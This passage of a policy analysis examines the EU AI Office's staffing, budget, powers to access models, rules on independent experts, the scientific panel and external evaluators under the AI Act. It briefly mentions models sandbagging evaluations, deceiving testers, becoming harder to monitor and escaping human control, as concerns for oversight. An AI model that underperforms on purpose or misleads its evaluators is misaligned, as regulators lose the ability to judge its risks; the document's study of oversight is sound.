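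The Office can also call on the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Under the 2024 decision, the Office works on model testing with the JRC's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. In October 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the JRC was studying American, European and Chinese models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Anyone can download the Chinese models, so the JRC runs them on its own secure computers and needs no special access from their developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple of Chinese models and already has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

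The JRC and ENISA are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy and finance can try AI tools on mock networks. The AI Office could probably use similar networks for its own tests. But a second Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's study, so the study can't replace an evaluation designed to answer a legal question.

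### What the scientists do in a compliance dialogue

The Commission prefers to start with a technical compliance dialogue, which needs scientists even when nobody is under investigation. A provider that follows the Code of Practice gives the Office a safety and security framework, which describes how it manages risk in general, and a report on each model. A lawyer can review some of this material without help by using a checklist. In October 2026 the Commission published a detailed checklist of what a framework should contain about responsibility for risk, based on a legal analysis of the Code and on practice in other safety-critical industries.

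A scientist needs to read the test results, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that can work unattended for a day, and reports thorough tests, all on tasks that take less than an hour. Every number in the report may be correct. A lawyer could confirm that the company had covered each required risk and stop there, but someone who had used such agents would want to know how this one behaves after many hours of work.

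The scientist then has to turn the gap into a specific question, because a vague one gets an unclear answer, and correcting it can take another round of letters. The invented questions below show the difference that technical knowledge makes.

| Weak question | Better question | How the Office could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did you test the model's hacking ability? | How many attempts did the model make at each task, with which tools and what computing budget? | Compare the logs with the reported totals and rerun a few tasks |
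| Are the safeguards effective? | Who tried to get round them, for how many hours, and what did the best attempt achieve? | Have a member of staff try for a day on the version on sale |
| Has the model changed since the tests? | What did you change in the model, its instructions or its safeguards between the tested version and the version on sale? | Run one short set of tests on both versions |

Checking a provider's answer often means running the model, even if only on 20 tasks through an ordinary customer account. An office that can do this quickly can catch a misleading answer while its dialogue with the provider is still going on.

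The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about their safety incidents, according to reporting by Rapporteur that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Any competent investigator could ask for the number of incidents, but the question about monitoring had to come from someone who follows the research. Only someone who has spent time reading models' reasoning will be able to judge the reply.

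The Office can also open a more formal "structured dialogue" before it requests access to a model or orders a measure. Christoph adds that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. These companies will also take up more of the scientists' time, because the scientists will have to assess each company's own method of managing risk from scratch.

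Structured dialogues with providers can drag on without a result. Christoph warns that if the first ones end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them. Scientists can reduce that risk by stating at the outset what evidence would settle the matter, such as a rerun of named tests by a certain date. The lawyers then know when to move to formal powers.

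### Staff numbers and budget since 2024

The Commission first planned to staff the AI Office with about 100 people, 80 of them new recruits and 20 transferred from within the Commission (Kroet 2024, *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*). By the end of May 2024 the target was 140, with some 80 still to recruit (Euronews 2024). In December 2024 the Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act.

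The Office passed 100 people by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. It had more than 125 that autumn and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160. But by early June 2026 Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen was still giving the European Parliament a figure of "more than 140", in a reply covered by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office had taken two years to reach the size announced at its launch. (The Commission's own website still gave "more than 125" in May 2026, probably because nobody had updated it.)

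The numbers for the safety unit are harder to reconcile. Different figures appear in Virkkunen's reply, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and a New York Times investigation summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

| Figure | Date in 2026 | Source | What it probably counts |
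|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 | By early June | Pisonero Hernández | The whole safety unit, by the Commission's count |
| 36 | 28 July | Stan | The same unit, after departures or without some support staff |
| 38 "additional" people | 31 July | ABC News | Either new posts or the existing team presented as new |
| About 40 | 27 September | Uuk | The whole safety unit, rounded |

The difference between 36 and 40 is negligible. The figure of 38 matters more, because 38 new people would roughly double the unit. But 38 is also close to the unit's existing size, so the Associated Press may have mistaken a newly announced team for newly hired staff. If the 38 were new posts, few can have been filled by late September, when the New York Times still reported about 40 people in the unit.

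*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a separate plan to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, would make the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The 53 posts were for additional duties, so counting them as extra model evaluators would be a mistake.

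The Office started without new money. Under the 2024 decision, its permanent officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for projects such as supercomputing and cybersecurity, pays for its other staff and its operations. Kroet reports that Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute the funds and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra financing within the EU's long-term budget, which runs to the end of 2027. Any large increase in the Office's funding before 2028 would therefore probably have to come from another programme.

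### Why hiring is slow

Applicants send an expression of interest or answer a published call. According to Transformer, the hiring process takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime.

Pay is the obstacle critics mention most. Recent job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, at least eight times the highest advertised salary. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to make an exception for someone they badly want.

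The Commission also requires its staff to be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers. There is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities too, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is more likely an implicit political wish than a written rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface points out that the pool of European AI specialists is very small to begin with. Many go to the United States for higher pay or prefer European cities with more AI research than Brussels.

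Even so, the Office has attracted some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, was the first member of the safety unit, Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI. Some researchers will evidently take a large pay cut to work there, at least for a few years. They are less likely to wait half a year for an answer to their application, and shortening the hiring procedure would cost far less than competing on salary.

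### How the UK hired faster

AISI began in 2023 and, by Voss's count, had more than 150 staff by December 2024. The table shows how the two bodies stood in the second half of 2025, when Transformer compared them.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 125 | About 250 |
| Technical staff | 27 technology specialists hired in 2024 | About 90 |
| Pay | Fixed EU scales, $55,000 to $120,000 in recent postings | Above typical civil service pay |
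| Nationality | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at launch |
| Law to enforce | AI Act | None |

Comparisons of total staff can mislead in both directions, because most of the AI Office does not work on the safety of advanced models and most of AISI's staff are not technical. AISI's 90 or so technical staff outnumber those in the AI Office's safety unit by somewhere between two and four to one. The unit had more than 40 people in 2026, most of them technical. The funding figures, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, are also only a rough guide, because AISI's £100 million was a starting sum and not a yearly budget.

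Pay cannot explain the whole difference. AISI pays more than the rest of the British civil service but far less than leading AI companies, yet it recruited Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Petropoulos and Reddel report that within three months of its founding it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, because it treated such hires as a measure of its performance. The government had also freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Speed and open nationality rules probably helped AISI recruit as much as its salaries did.

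The AI Office could copy only some of this. Changing the citizenship rule for one office would be difficult, though it could contract with foreign specialists for particular tests. An enforcer also has to be more careful about hiring from the companies it supervises. A former OpenAI engineer who tests OpenAI's models at AISI has no part in deciding a fine, but at the AI Office the company's lawyers could object that the engineer was biased, in either direction. AISI may eventually face the same problem. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

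### How many people would be enough

The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for enforcement, so it recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article by AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts then asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. The article contrasts this with the current staff of 36. AI Founders expects a team of that size to enforce selectively, mostly in response to complaints, and thinks systematic enforcement would be realistic with even half the requested staff.

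Voss wanted more people sooner, and in December 2024 he called for over 200 staff in the Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety units by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would reach 200 by then, and Voss saw no reason to be less ambitious on AI. He also argued that the Office needs expertise in every systemic risk, in market developments and in the law, and must keep up with the technology. Since he expected the most advanced models to take up most of this capacity, his figure implies roughly 100 people or more for the safety unit.

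Voss's number is based on comparisons with other bodies, but it can also be judged against the workload. On the assumptions set out earlier, testing a dozen models a year in depth would take around 29 full-time scientists. If a majority of the safety unit's staff of just over 40 have technical backgrounds, it has at least 21 scientists and engineers, enough to screen a dozen models and test a few thoroughly. But these staff also read providers' reports and answer the lawyers' questions. Many of them specialise in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen, so the unit probably has less expertise in biological risks or the manipulation of users.

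On these numbers, a safety unit of about 100 people looks easy to justify. That would be enough to run a full programme of tests, have a second specialist in each field, and conduct several dialogues at once. The argument for 160 or 200 depends more on how many new models appear each year and how much of the extra work under the Omnibus falls to the same staff.

The Commission would also have to recruit these people. Growing from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030 means adding about 28 a year. If one in ten leaves annually, the Office has to hire nearly 40 a year. The entire AI Office, including lawyers and policy staff, grew by about 37 a year between December 2024 and June 2026. Unless recruitment changes, a bigger budget may mostly add posts that stay vacant.

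In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a related argument in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the three groups asked for the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power used and evaluation results. This is a more useful target than a headcount. The Commission could show that it had met the target by reporting how many providers' claims its staff had checked in a year and how many were wrong.

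### The case for employing scientists directly

Continuity is a strong reason to keep scientists in-house. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers in August 2026 and was still pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details in November. Whoever reads the latest answers needs to know what the companies said before, which points they avoided and what their models could do at the time. A contractor hired for one evaluation would have to learn all this from the file, and would take that knowledge with them when the contract ended.

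Confidentiality is another reason. A provider will probably speak more freely about an unreleased model or an unfixed security flaw to officials than to a consultancy that may later work for a competitor. The Office can also keep its own tests secret from providers.

Regulators also need in-house scientists to judge contractors' work and design sensible rules. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that choosing compute thresholds or specifying what a company must make auditable requires people who understand how models are trained and deployed.

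One serious objection to employing scientists inside the regulator is that their skills date quickly. Someone the Office hired in 2024 to test chatbots now has to test agents that work for hours without supervision. Officials who spend their days reading reports will fall behind faster than evaluators who work with new models every week. The Office can slow this by reserving part of each scientist's time for hands-on testing and by exchanging staff with AISI or universities, though both leave less staff time for casework.

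The AI Office also loses staff, including at least two people who moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. In a small unit, one departure can remove the only specialist in a subject. A move to an AI company is worse, because the company gains someone who knows which tests the Office runs and what it tends to examine. Barring staff from joining a supervised company for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would also put off some of the people the Office most wants to hire.

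Cost is a weaker objection. If the Commission hired another 124 people to reach 160 and paid each $120,000, the top of the advertised range, the salaries would come to about $15 million a year. Computers, pensions and office space would add to that, but the total would still be small for a body that supervises some of the largest companies in the world. It would be harder to persuade the Commission to take the money from something else.

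Political direction is the most difficult problem, because in-house scientists work for the institution that decides whether to act on their findings. Petropoulos and Reddel questioned whether one organisation should promote innovation, ensure safety and regulate when many of those aims conflict. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. The newspaper also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Voss, who belongs to von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The United States has a similar problem, where CAISI's staff report to the White House and the centre has stopped publishing its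 research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Handing the testing to contractors would not remove this pressure, because the Commission would still choose them and decide what to do with their results. It would help more if the Office's scientists published their methods where they safely could and recorded their findings before commissioners discussed a case. The independent experts on the scientific panel can also object publicly more easily than the Office's employees if the Commission ignores a warning.

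## Model access and experts appointed by the regulator

Outside experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model can use the Commission's powers of access. Articles 2 to 4 of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 set out how the Commission will obtain that access and choose the experts.

### From suspicion to an access decision

If the AI Office suspects that a new model can break into company networks more easily than its provider reported, it can test the model for compliance only after the provider's documents have proved insufficient. The European Commission's text of Article 92 sets no such condition for investigating systemic risk, so a warning from the scientific panel could lead directly to testing. The Office must consult the Board in both cases but does not need the Board's consent.

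A request for access must contain much the same formal details as a request for information. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the decision must also specify which technical means, tools and components the provider has to make available, and on what conditions. Officials therefore have to plan most of the tests before they have seen the model. They may need a second decision halfway through if they ask for too little. But the regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the provider can object if they ask for everything.

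### What the provider has to open

Article 2 names several kinds of access. The table shows what each could add in the network case.

| Access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Run the model against test networks, much as a business customer could |
| Internal access | Test unreleased versions, or a version that does not refuse |
| Source code | Check whether the safeguards work as the provider described |
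| Model weights (the parameters) | Retrain the model, or run it on the Commission's own computers |
| Hosting infrastructure | See which filters surround the model and confirm that the tested version is the one on sale |
| System state | Stop an agent halfway through an attack, change its memory or tools, and see what it does next |

The Commission may also demand every level of access that the provider's employees have. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, which objected that this was "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". Under that standard, a company that keeps most of its staff away from the weights might have had to give the Commission less access than a careless competitor. The final text addresses this by adding that access "is not limited to" what employees have, though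 the association probably wanted a different solution.

CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, wanted the Commission to prefer APIs and use deeper access only as a last resort, because source code and weights are among a provider's most valuable secrets. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, took the opposite view. In the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argued that API tests miss some systemic risks. He cited METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (deliberate underperformance).

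CCIA Europe's order of preference makes sense when the Office is trying to prove that a model is dangerous, since one genuine break-in through an API is enough to prove it. It works badly when the model fails every test and the Office needs to know why. The Office's legal right to a model's weights is also not certain. Article 92 mentions source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but not weights. The phrase looks broad enough to include them, though a provider could ask a court to decide.

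The decision can also set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work it handles at once). If an evaluation needs 1,000 runs of eight hours each, it takes 67 days when the provider allows five runs at a time, but a little over three days when it allows 100. A provider could therefore formally grant full access and still make the evaluation impractical, which is presumably why Article 2 also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" it.

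### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that records every prompt can read the Commission's tests and could block those particular attacks. The next round of tests would then show an improvement even though the model was no harder for real attackers to exploit. Uuk supported the power because providers might adapt a model's behaviour in this way.

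CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop the restriction on logging. Logs help providers detect intruders, and the AI Act requires good cybersecurity for these models. If someone stole an evaluator's password, the logs might be the only sign of the intrusion. CCIA Europe proposed that evaluators work in a controlled environment under confidentiality commitments, with logging left on.

The most important objection for enforcement is in the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), written for a profession that uses these models in insurance and pensions. It points out that inspectors normally treat an audit trail as a safeguard. Without one, the Commission may struggle to show what its evaluators did, and so to justify a measure against the provider. The regulation does not prevent the Commission from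 keeping its own logs, but the provider would then have only its opponent's record to check. A sealed log that neither side could read or alter during the evaluation would probably meet both concerns.

If the provider hands over the weights and the experts run the model on the Commission's computers, the provider cannot watch the tests, but thieves have another place to steal the weights from. Testing on the provider's own systems avoids that added risk of theft but makes it easier for the provider to watch. The Office will have to decide in each case which risk is greater.

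### How the Commission chooses experts

Under Article 4, the Commission normally appoints experts through a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It can use such a call to set up a standing list and later appoint people from it without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through ordinary public procurement, which probably suits companies and university laboratories better than individuals.

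A standing list looks most useful for urgent cases, because the Commission recruits the experts in advance. Recruiting the scientific panel took almost a year, so experts found through a new call after an incident could arrive far too late.

The regulation leaves it to each call for experts to specify the skills required. The Actuarial Association of Europe noted that the draft covered independence and confidentiality in some detail but not technical competence, and asked for guidance that would bring in people with strong statistical expertise. Uuk wanted experts to have experience in evaluating general-purpose models and in adversarial testing. The final text adopts neither suggestion. This could matter because a skilled hacker with no statistical training might report 50 failed attacks as proof that a model is safe.

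### The independence test

Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and contracts with the provider under review or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert, so the Commission could still appoint someone who finished a contract with a competitor of the provider under review eight months ago.

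The rules are looser than those of some other EU bodies. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five. He proposed that the Commission phase in its restrictions. Until August 2028, it would accept people straight from AI companies if they had cut their current ties, because so few others are qualified. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert, as would one with the provider under evaluation in the two years before that.

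That is a sensible way to build a new profession, but it would be awkward in a contested case, because a provider would object if a competitor's former employee examined its source code. Uuk also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment, since someone hoping for a job may be lenient with a future employer. The regulation contains no such ban, although it requires outside experts who see the case file on a provider's behalf to report certain later jobs for three years.

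A provider can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an appointed expert lacks the necessary expertise or independence. The Commission may then end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point. It may also do so if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Article 3 does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection. This makes objections less useful as a delaying tactic, but the Commission could discover a conflict after weeks of testing and have to start again. (The clause on ending an appointment also refers to the wrong paragraph for these observations, a slip that a provider's lawyers may try to exploit.)

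CCIA Europe also worried that one expert might evaluate several competing providers and leak secrets between them. Banning experts from evaluating more than one provider would be expensive. If the Office tested models from six providers in five risk areas, and each team covered one area, it would need at least 30 teams instead of five. The final text makes previous evaluations for the Commission one factor in the independence test, which is a reasonable compromise as long as officials do not start counting experience against an expert.

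### What the consultation changed

CCIA Europe and the Future of Life Institute responded to the draft in April 2026, and the Commission adopted the final text on 20 July. The table compares what the two organisations asked for on access and experts.

| Issue | CCIA Europe | Uuk | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | APIs first, deeper access as a last resort | Deep access, including versions without safeguards | Deep access, if appropriate to the evaluation's objectives; does not name versions without safeguards |
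| Logging | Remove the power | Keep it | Power kept |
| Conflicted experts | Let providers object formally | Require the Commission to remove them | Providers can object; Commission may remove experts |
| Declarations of interest | Not raised | Compulsory and public, covering family | Compulsory, covering family; no general duty to publish |
| Panel members as evaluators | Open procurement instead | Not raised | Direct appointment kept |
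| Experts' security | Compulsory and verified by the Commission | Not raised | Commission must assess it; experts must maintain it |
| Results | Not raised | Publish a summary | No duty to publish |

The Commission kept nearly all of its access powers and made most of its concessions on procedure. The draft would have let it make providers "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, but the final text keeps only "disable". A provider can turn its logging back on afterwards without rebuilding it. The Commission may now invite providers to suggest how to share real-time data. It also raised their minimum time to answer preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

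Uuk got the declarations of interest and the procedure for removing experts that he had asked for. His request for longer evaluations of riskier models had no visible effect, so each case team will have to negotiate evaluation time with officials who may be in a hurry.

### The scientific panel

The panel is a source of evaluators and can prompt the Office to investigate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows at most 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. At least four fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any of those countries. The Office and the JRC jointly provide the secretariat.

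Recruitment to the scientific panel was slow. The Commission opened its call for applications on 16 June 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and announced the members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, including at least one from each of the 27 EU countries, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Eleven members, one fewer than the limit, come from outside the EU and its three associated countries, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. The panel therefore gives the Office access to people it could not employ under its citizenship rule.

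Panel members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their term. They must also publish their interests. Unlike the test for appointed experts, the panel's rules set no minimum look-back period, so someone could join the panel the month after leaving an AI company. If the Commission then wanted that person to evaluate a model, it would have to consider the earlier contract.

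These rules cover ties to companies more fully than ties to the Commission. The panel's list, updated on 5 November 2026, includes an Alessandro Abate from Italy, presumably the Oxford professor who is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. If he holds both posts, he advises the Office and sits on the body that is supposed to warn it independently. One vote in 60 will rarely decide the outcome, but the Commission could remove doubts about his independence by asking him not to vote on alerts.

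CCIA Europe argued that panel members should not evaluate models because the AI Act does not give the panel that task. This legal argument is weak, since Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The association's concern about impartiality is more persuasive. A member who has voted to send the Office an alert about a model may find it hard to report later that the model is harmless. When the Commission appoints a panel member as an evaluator, it has to check whether the evaluation could compromise the member's current work for the panel, but the panel's rules do not require it to check whether that work could compromise the evaluation. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing evaluators who took no part in the alert.

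### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can use it to report that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should carry the extra duties. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must approve it, which takes 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied that information.

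The panel has little power to gather evidence itself. If it needs confidential documents from a provider, the member leading the work must first get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office then has up to two weeks to decide whether the request is justified. If it agrees, the Commission asks the provider for the documents, and only the lead member and two contributors may see them. As a result, 31 members might have to vote for an alert when only three of them have read the most important evidence.

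Public evidence will often be enough, as it probably would be for a widely reported incident. The arrangement is much weaker for a dangerous unreleased model, because almost all the evidence is inside the company. Pay may also be a problem. The Commission pays members for tasks the Office requests but not for alerts they start themselves, so the panel's most independent work depends on busy academics volunteering their time.

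By late November 2026 the panel had spent most of its time on advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, model monitoring, and AI systems that improve themselves, and later contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it met in person for the first time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Almost a quarter of the way through their two-year term, members were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social harms, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

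### Claude Mythos Preview and access by consent

The Office could not yet compel anyone to provide access to a model when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The Commission's powers did not begin until August, so any European authority that wanted to test the model before then needed Anthropic's agreement.

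AISI, which also depended on the company's goodwill, published detailed tests of the model's cyber abilities within six days. An analysis by Farrell, summarised in the EU AI Act Newsletter, contrasts this with the EU's position. The AI Act already covered the risk and gave the Office a legal basis to seek some oversight if Anthropic planned to deploy the model in the EU. Farrell recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers.

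The Office could now demand access to such a model if the AI Act applied to it, but would struggle to match AISI's speed. If the Office took two weeks to consult the Board and draft the decision, then gave the provider another two weeks to set up access, testing would begin after a month, even if the experts were ready to start. Compulsory access suits a deep investigation of a reluctant company, but voluntary access is more useful in the first days after a model appears. The Office therefore has good reason to maintain good relations with providers. ENISA obtained its access to American models even though the AI Act gave it no power to compel providers to grant it.

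### What contracting adds

The Office can also pay for expertise before it has a case. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts for technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million in total. Five of the contracts each covered one subject: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents.

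That comes to an average of €1.5 million per contract. At an assumed €100 an hour, the 3,200 hours of specialist work needed to calibrate 50 long tasks would cost €320,000. Each contract could therefore pay for four or five such sets of tasks but little else, and it would not keep a large team on call for years. Even if contractors build tests in advance, the Commission still needs the provider's consent or a decision under Article 92 to access the provider's model.

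Outside experts cover subjects that are rarely needed, and they also help when several models need assessment at once. The safety unit is probably about a dozen scientists and engineers short of the number needed to assess two models in six weeks. Appointed experts could fill that gap if the Commission had already checked them for conflicts of interest and reviewed their security arrangements.

### Where outside experts leave the Office exposed

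The field is small. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the panel's 60 experts are current or former members of one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. People who know each other this well may share blind spots, and will often have to review the work of friends.

Experience and independence also tend to conflict, because most people who have tested advanced models in depth have done so by arrangement with the companies that made them. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Someone with that background probably knows more about how models deceive their testers than most academics do, but a provider could challenge the appointment because of those contracts. If the Commission excluded everyone with such ties, it might be left with people who have only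 read about the work. Uuk suggested that the Commission fund independent evaluation organisations, train new evaluators and keep a public register of those who have worked with the Office. These measures would take years to make much difference, so there is reason to start soon.

Security is a more immediate problem. An expert with a copy of a leading model's weights would be an obvious target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. Article 3 requires the Commission to assess experts' security before appointing them. It also applies the AI Act's rules for public authorities to experts, who must protect data and delete it once it is no longer needed. But the Commission could probably meet the assessment requirement by reading a description of the expert's precautions, and ending an appointment after a leak would not recover stolen weights. Making experts work on computers the Commission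 controls would be safer, though an American company's most advanced model would need much stronger protection than the downloadable models the JRC already runs.

The Office could check the experts' work by giving them an older model along with the new one, without revealing that it already knows what the older model can do. If the experts missed abilities that the Office's own scientists had found, their failure to find any in the new model would be weak evidence that it had none. The check would add to the evaluation's cost, and it would work only if the Office had tested the older model thoroughly itself.

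## Evaluators engaged by the companies under review

Outside evaluators working with the provider may have been testing a model for months before the Commission appoints experts to examine it. The Code of Practice often requires the provider to engage such evaluators, and their reports are some of the earliest technical evidence the AI Office receives.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

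The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code's chapter on safety and security, not from the AI Act itself. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for each such risk, in addition to running its own tests. The Code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, so a company that has not signed, such as Meta, can avoid outside testing if it persuades the Commission that its alternative is adequate.

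The Code lets a signatory skip outside testing in two cases. It can do so for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

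The exception for similar models will probably matter more, because some companies now release a new model every few weeks. A provider relies partly on lightweight benchmarks to show that the exception applies. If those benchmarks miss a new hacking ability, the provider will skip the outside test that might have caught it.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards. Signatories may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct. These protections should make evaluators less afraid to publish a harsh report, though signatories still choose which applicants to admit.

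The evaluators' findings reach the AI Office through the provider. The provider sends the Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale, and includes any available reports from external evaluators. It must explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, why an exception applied. Confidentiality agreements can limit what the provider passes on. The Office could probably get the withheld information through a formal request, since a contract between a company and its evaluator does not bind the Commission.

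### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

People can disagree widely about what "qualified" and "independent" mean, so the AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on both. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office selected 20 organisations and 19 took part.

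A qualified evaluator must know the subject, such as biology or cyberattacks, and be skilled in running evaluations of systemic risk. An independent evaluator must be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants were broadly positive, but suggested clarifying the scoring system and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded to their questions and concerns at the workshop and in the report, and said its views might change as the field develops.

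The Office plans to publish all or part of the scoring system. Keeping some of it private would make it harder for evaluators to game, but a provider could then struggle to predict whether the Office would accept the evaluator it chose.

The scores would apply only to evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the scientific panel and the experts the Commission appoints, who have their own rules. The same organisation could therefore face different tests depending on whether a company or the Commission engages it. The Office chose participants for their experience in evaluating models or their published work on AI governance, so some of them will probably be among the first organisations it scores. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it could produce criteria that favour established evaluators over new ones.

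METR would be difficult for any scoring system to classify. It says it is funded mainly by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computation from these companies, in the form of tokens (the units in which they meter use of their models). METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, so the Office would be scoring its own contractor.

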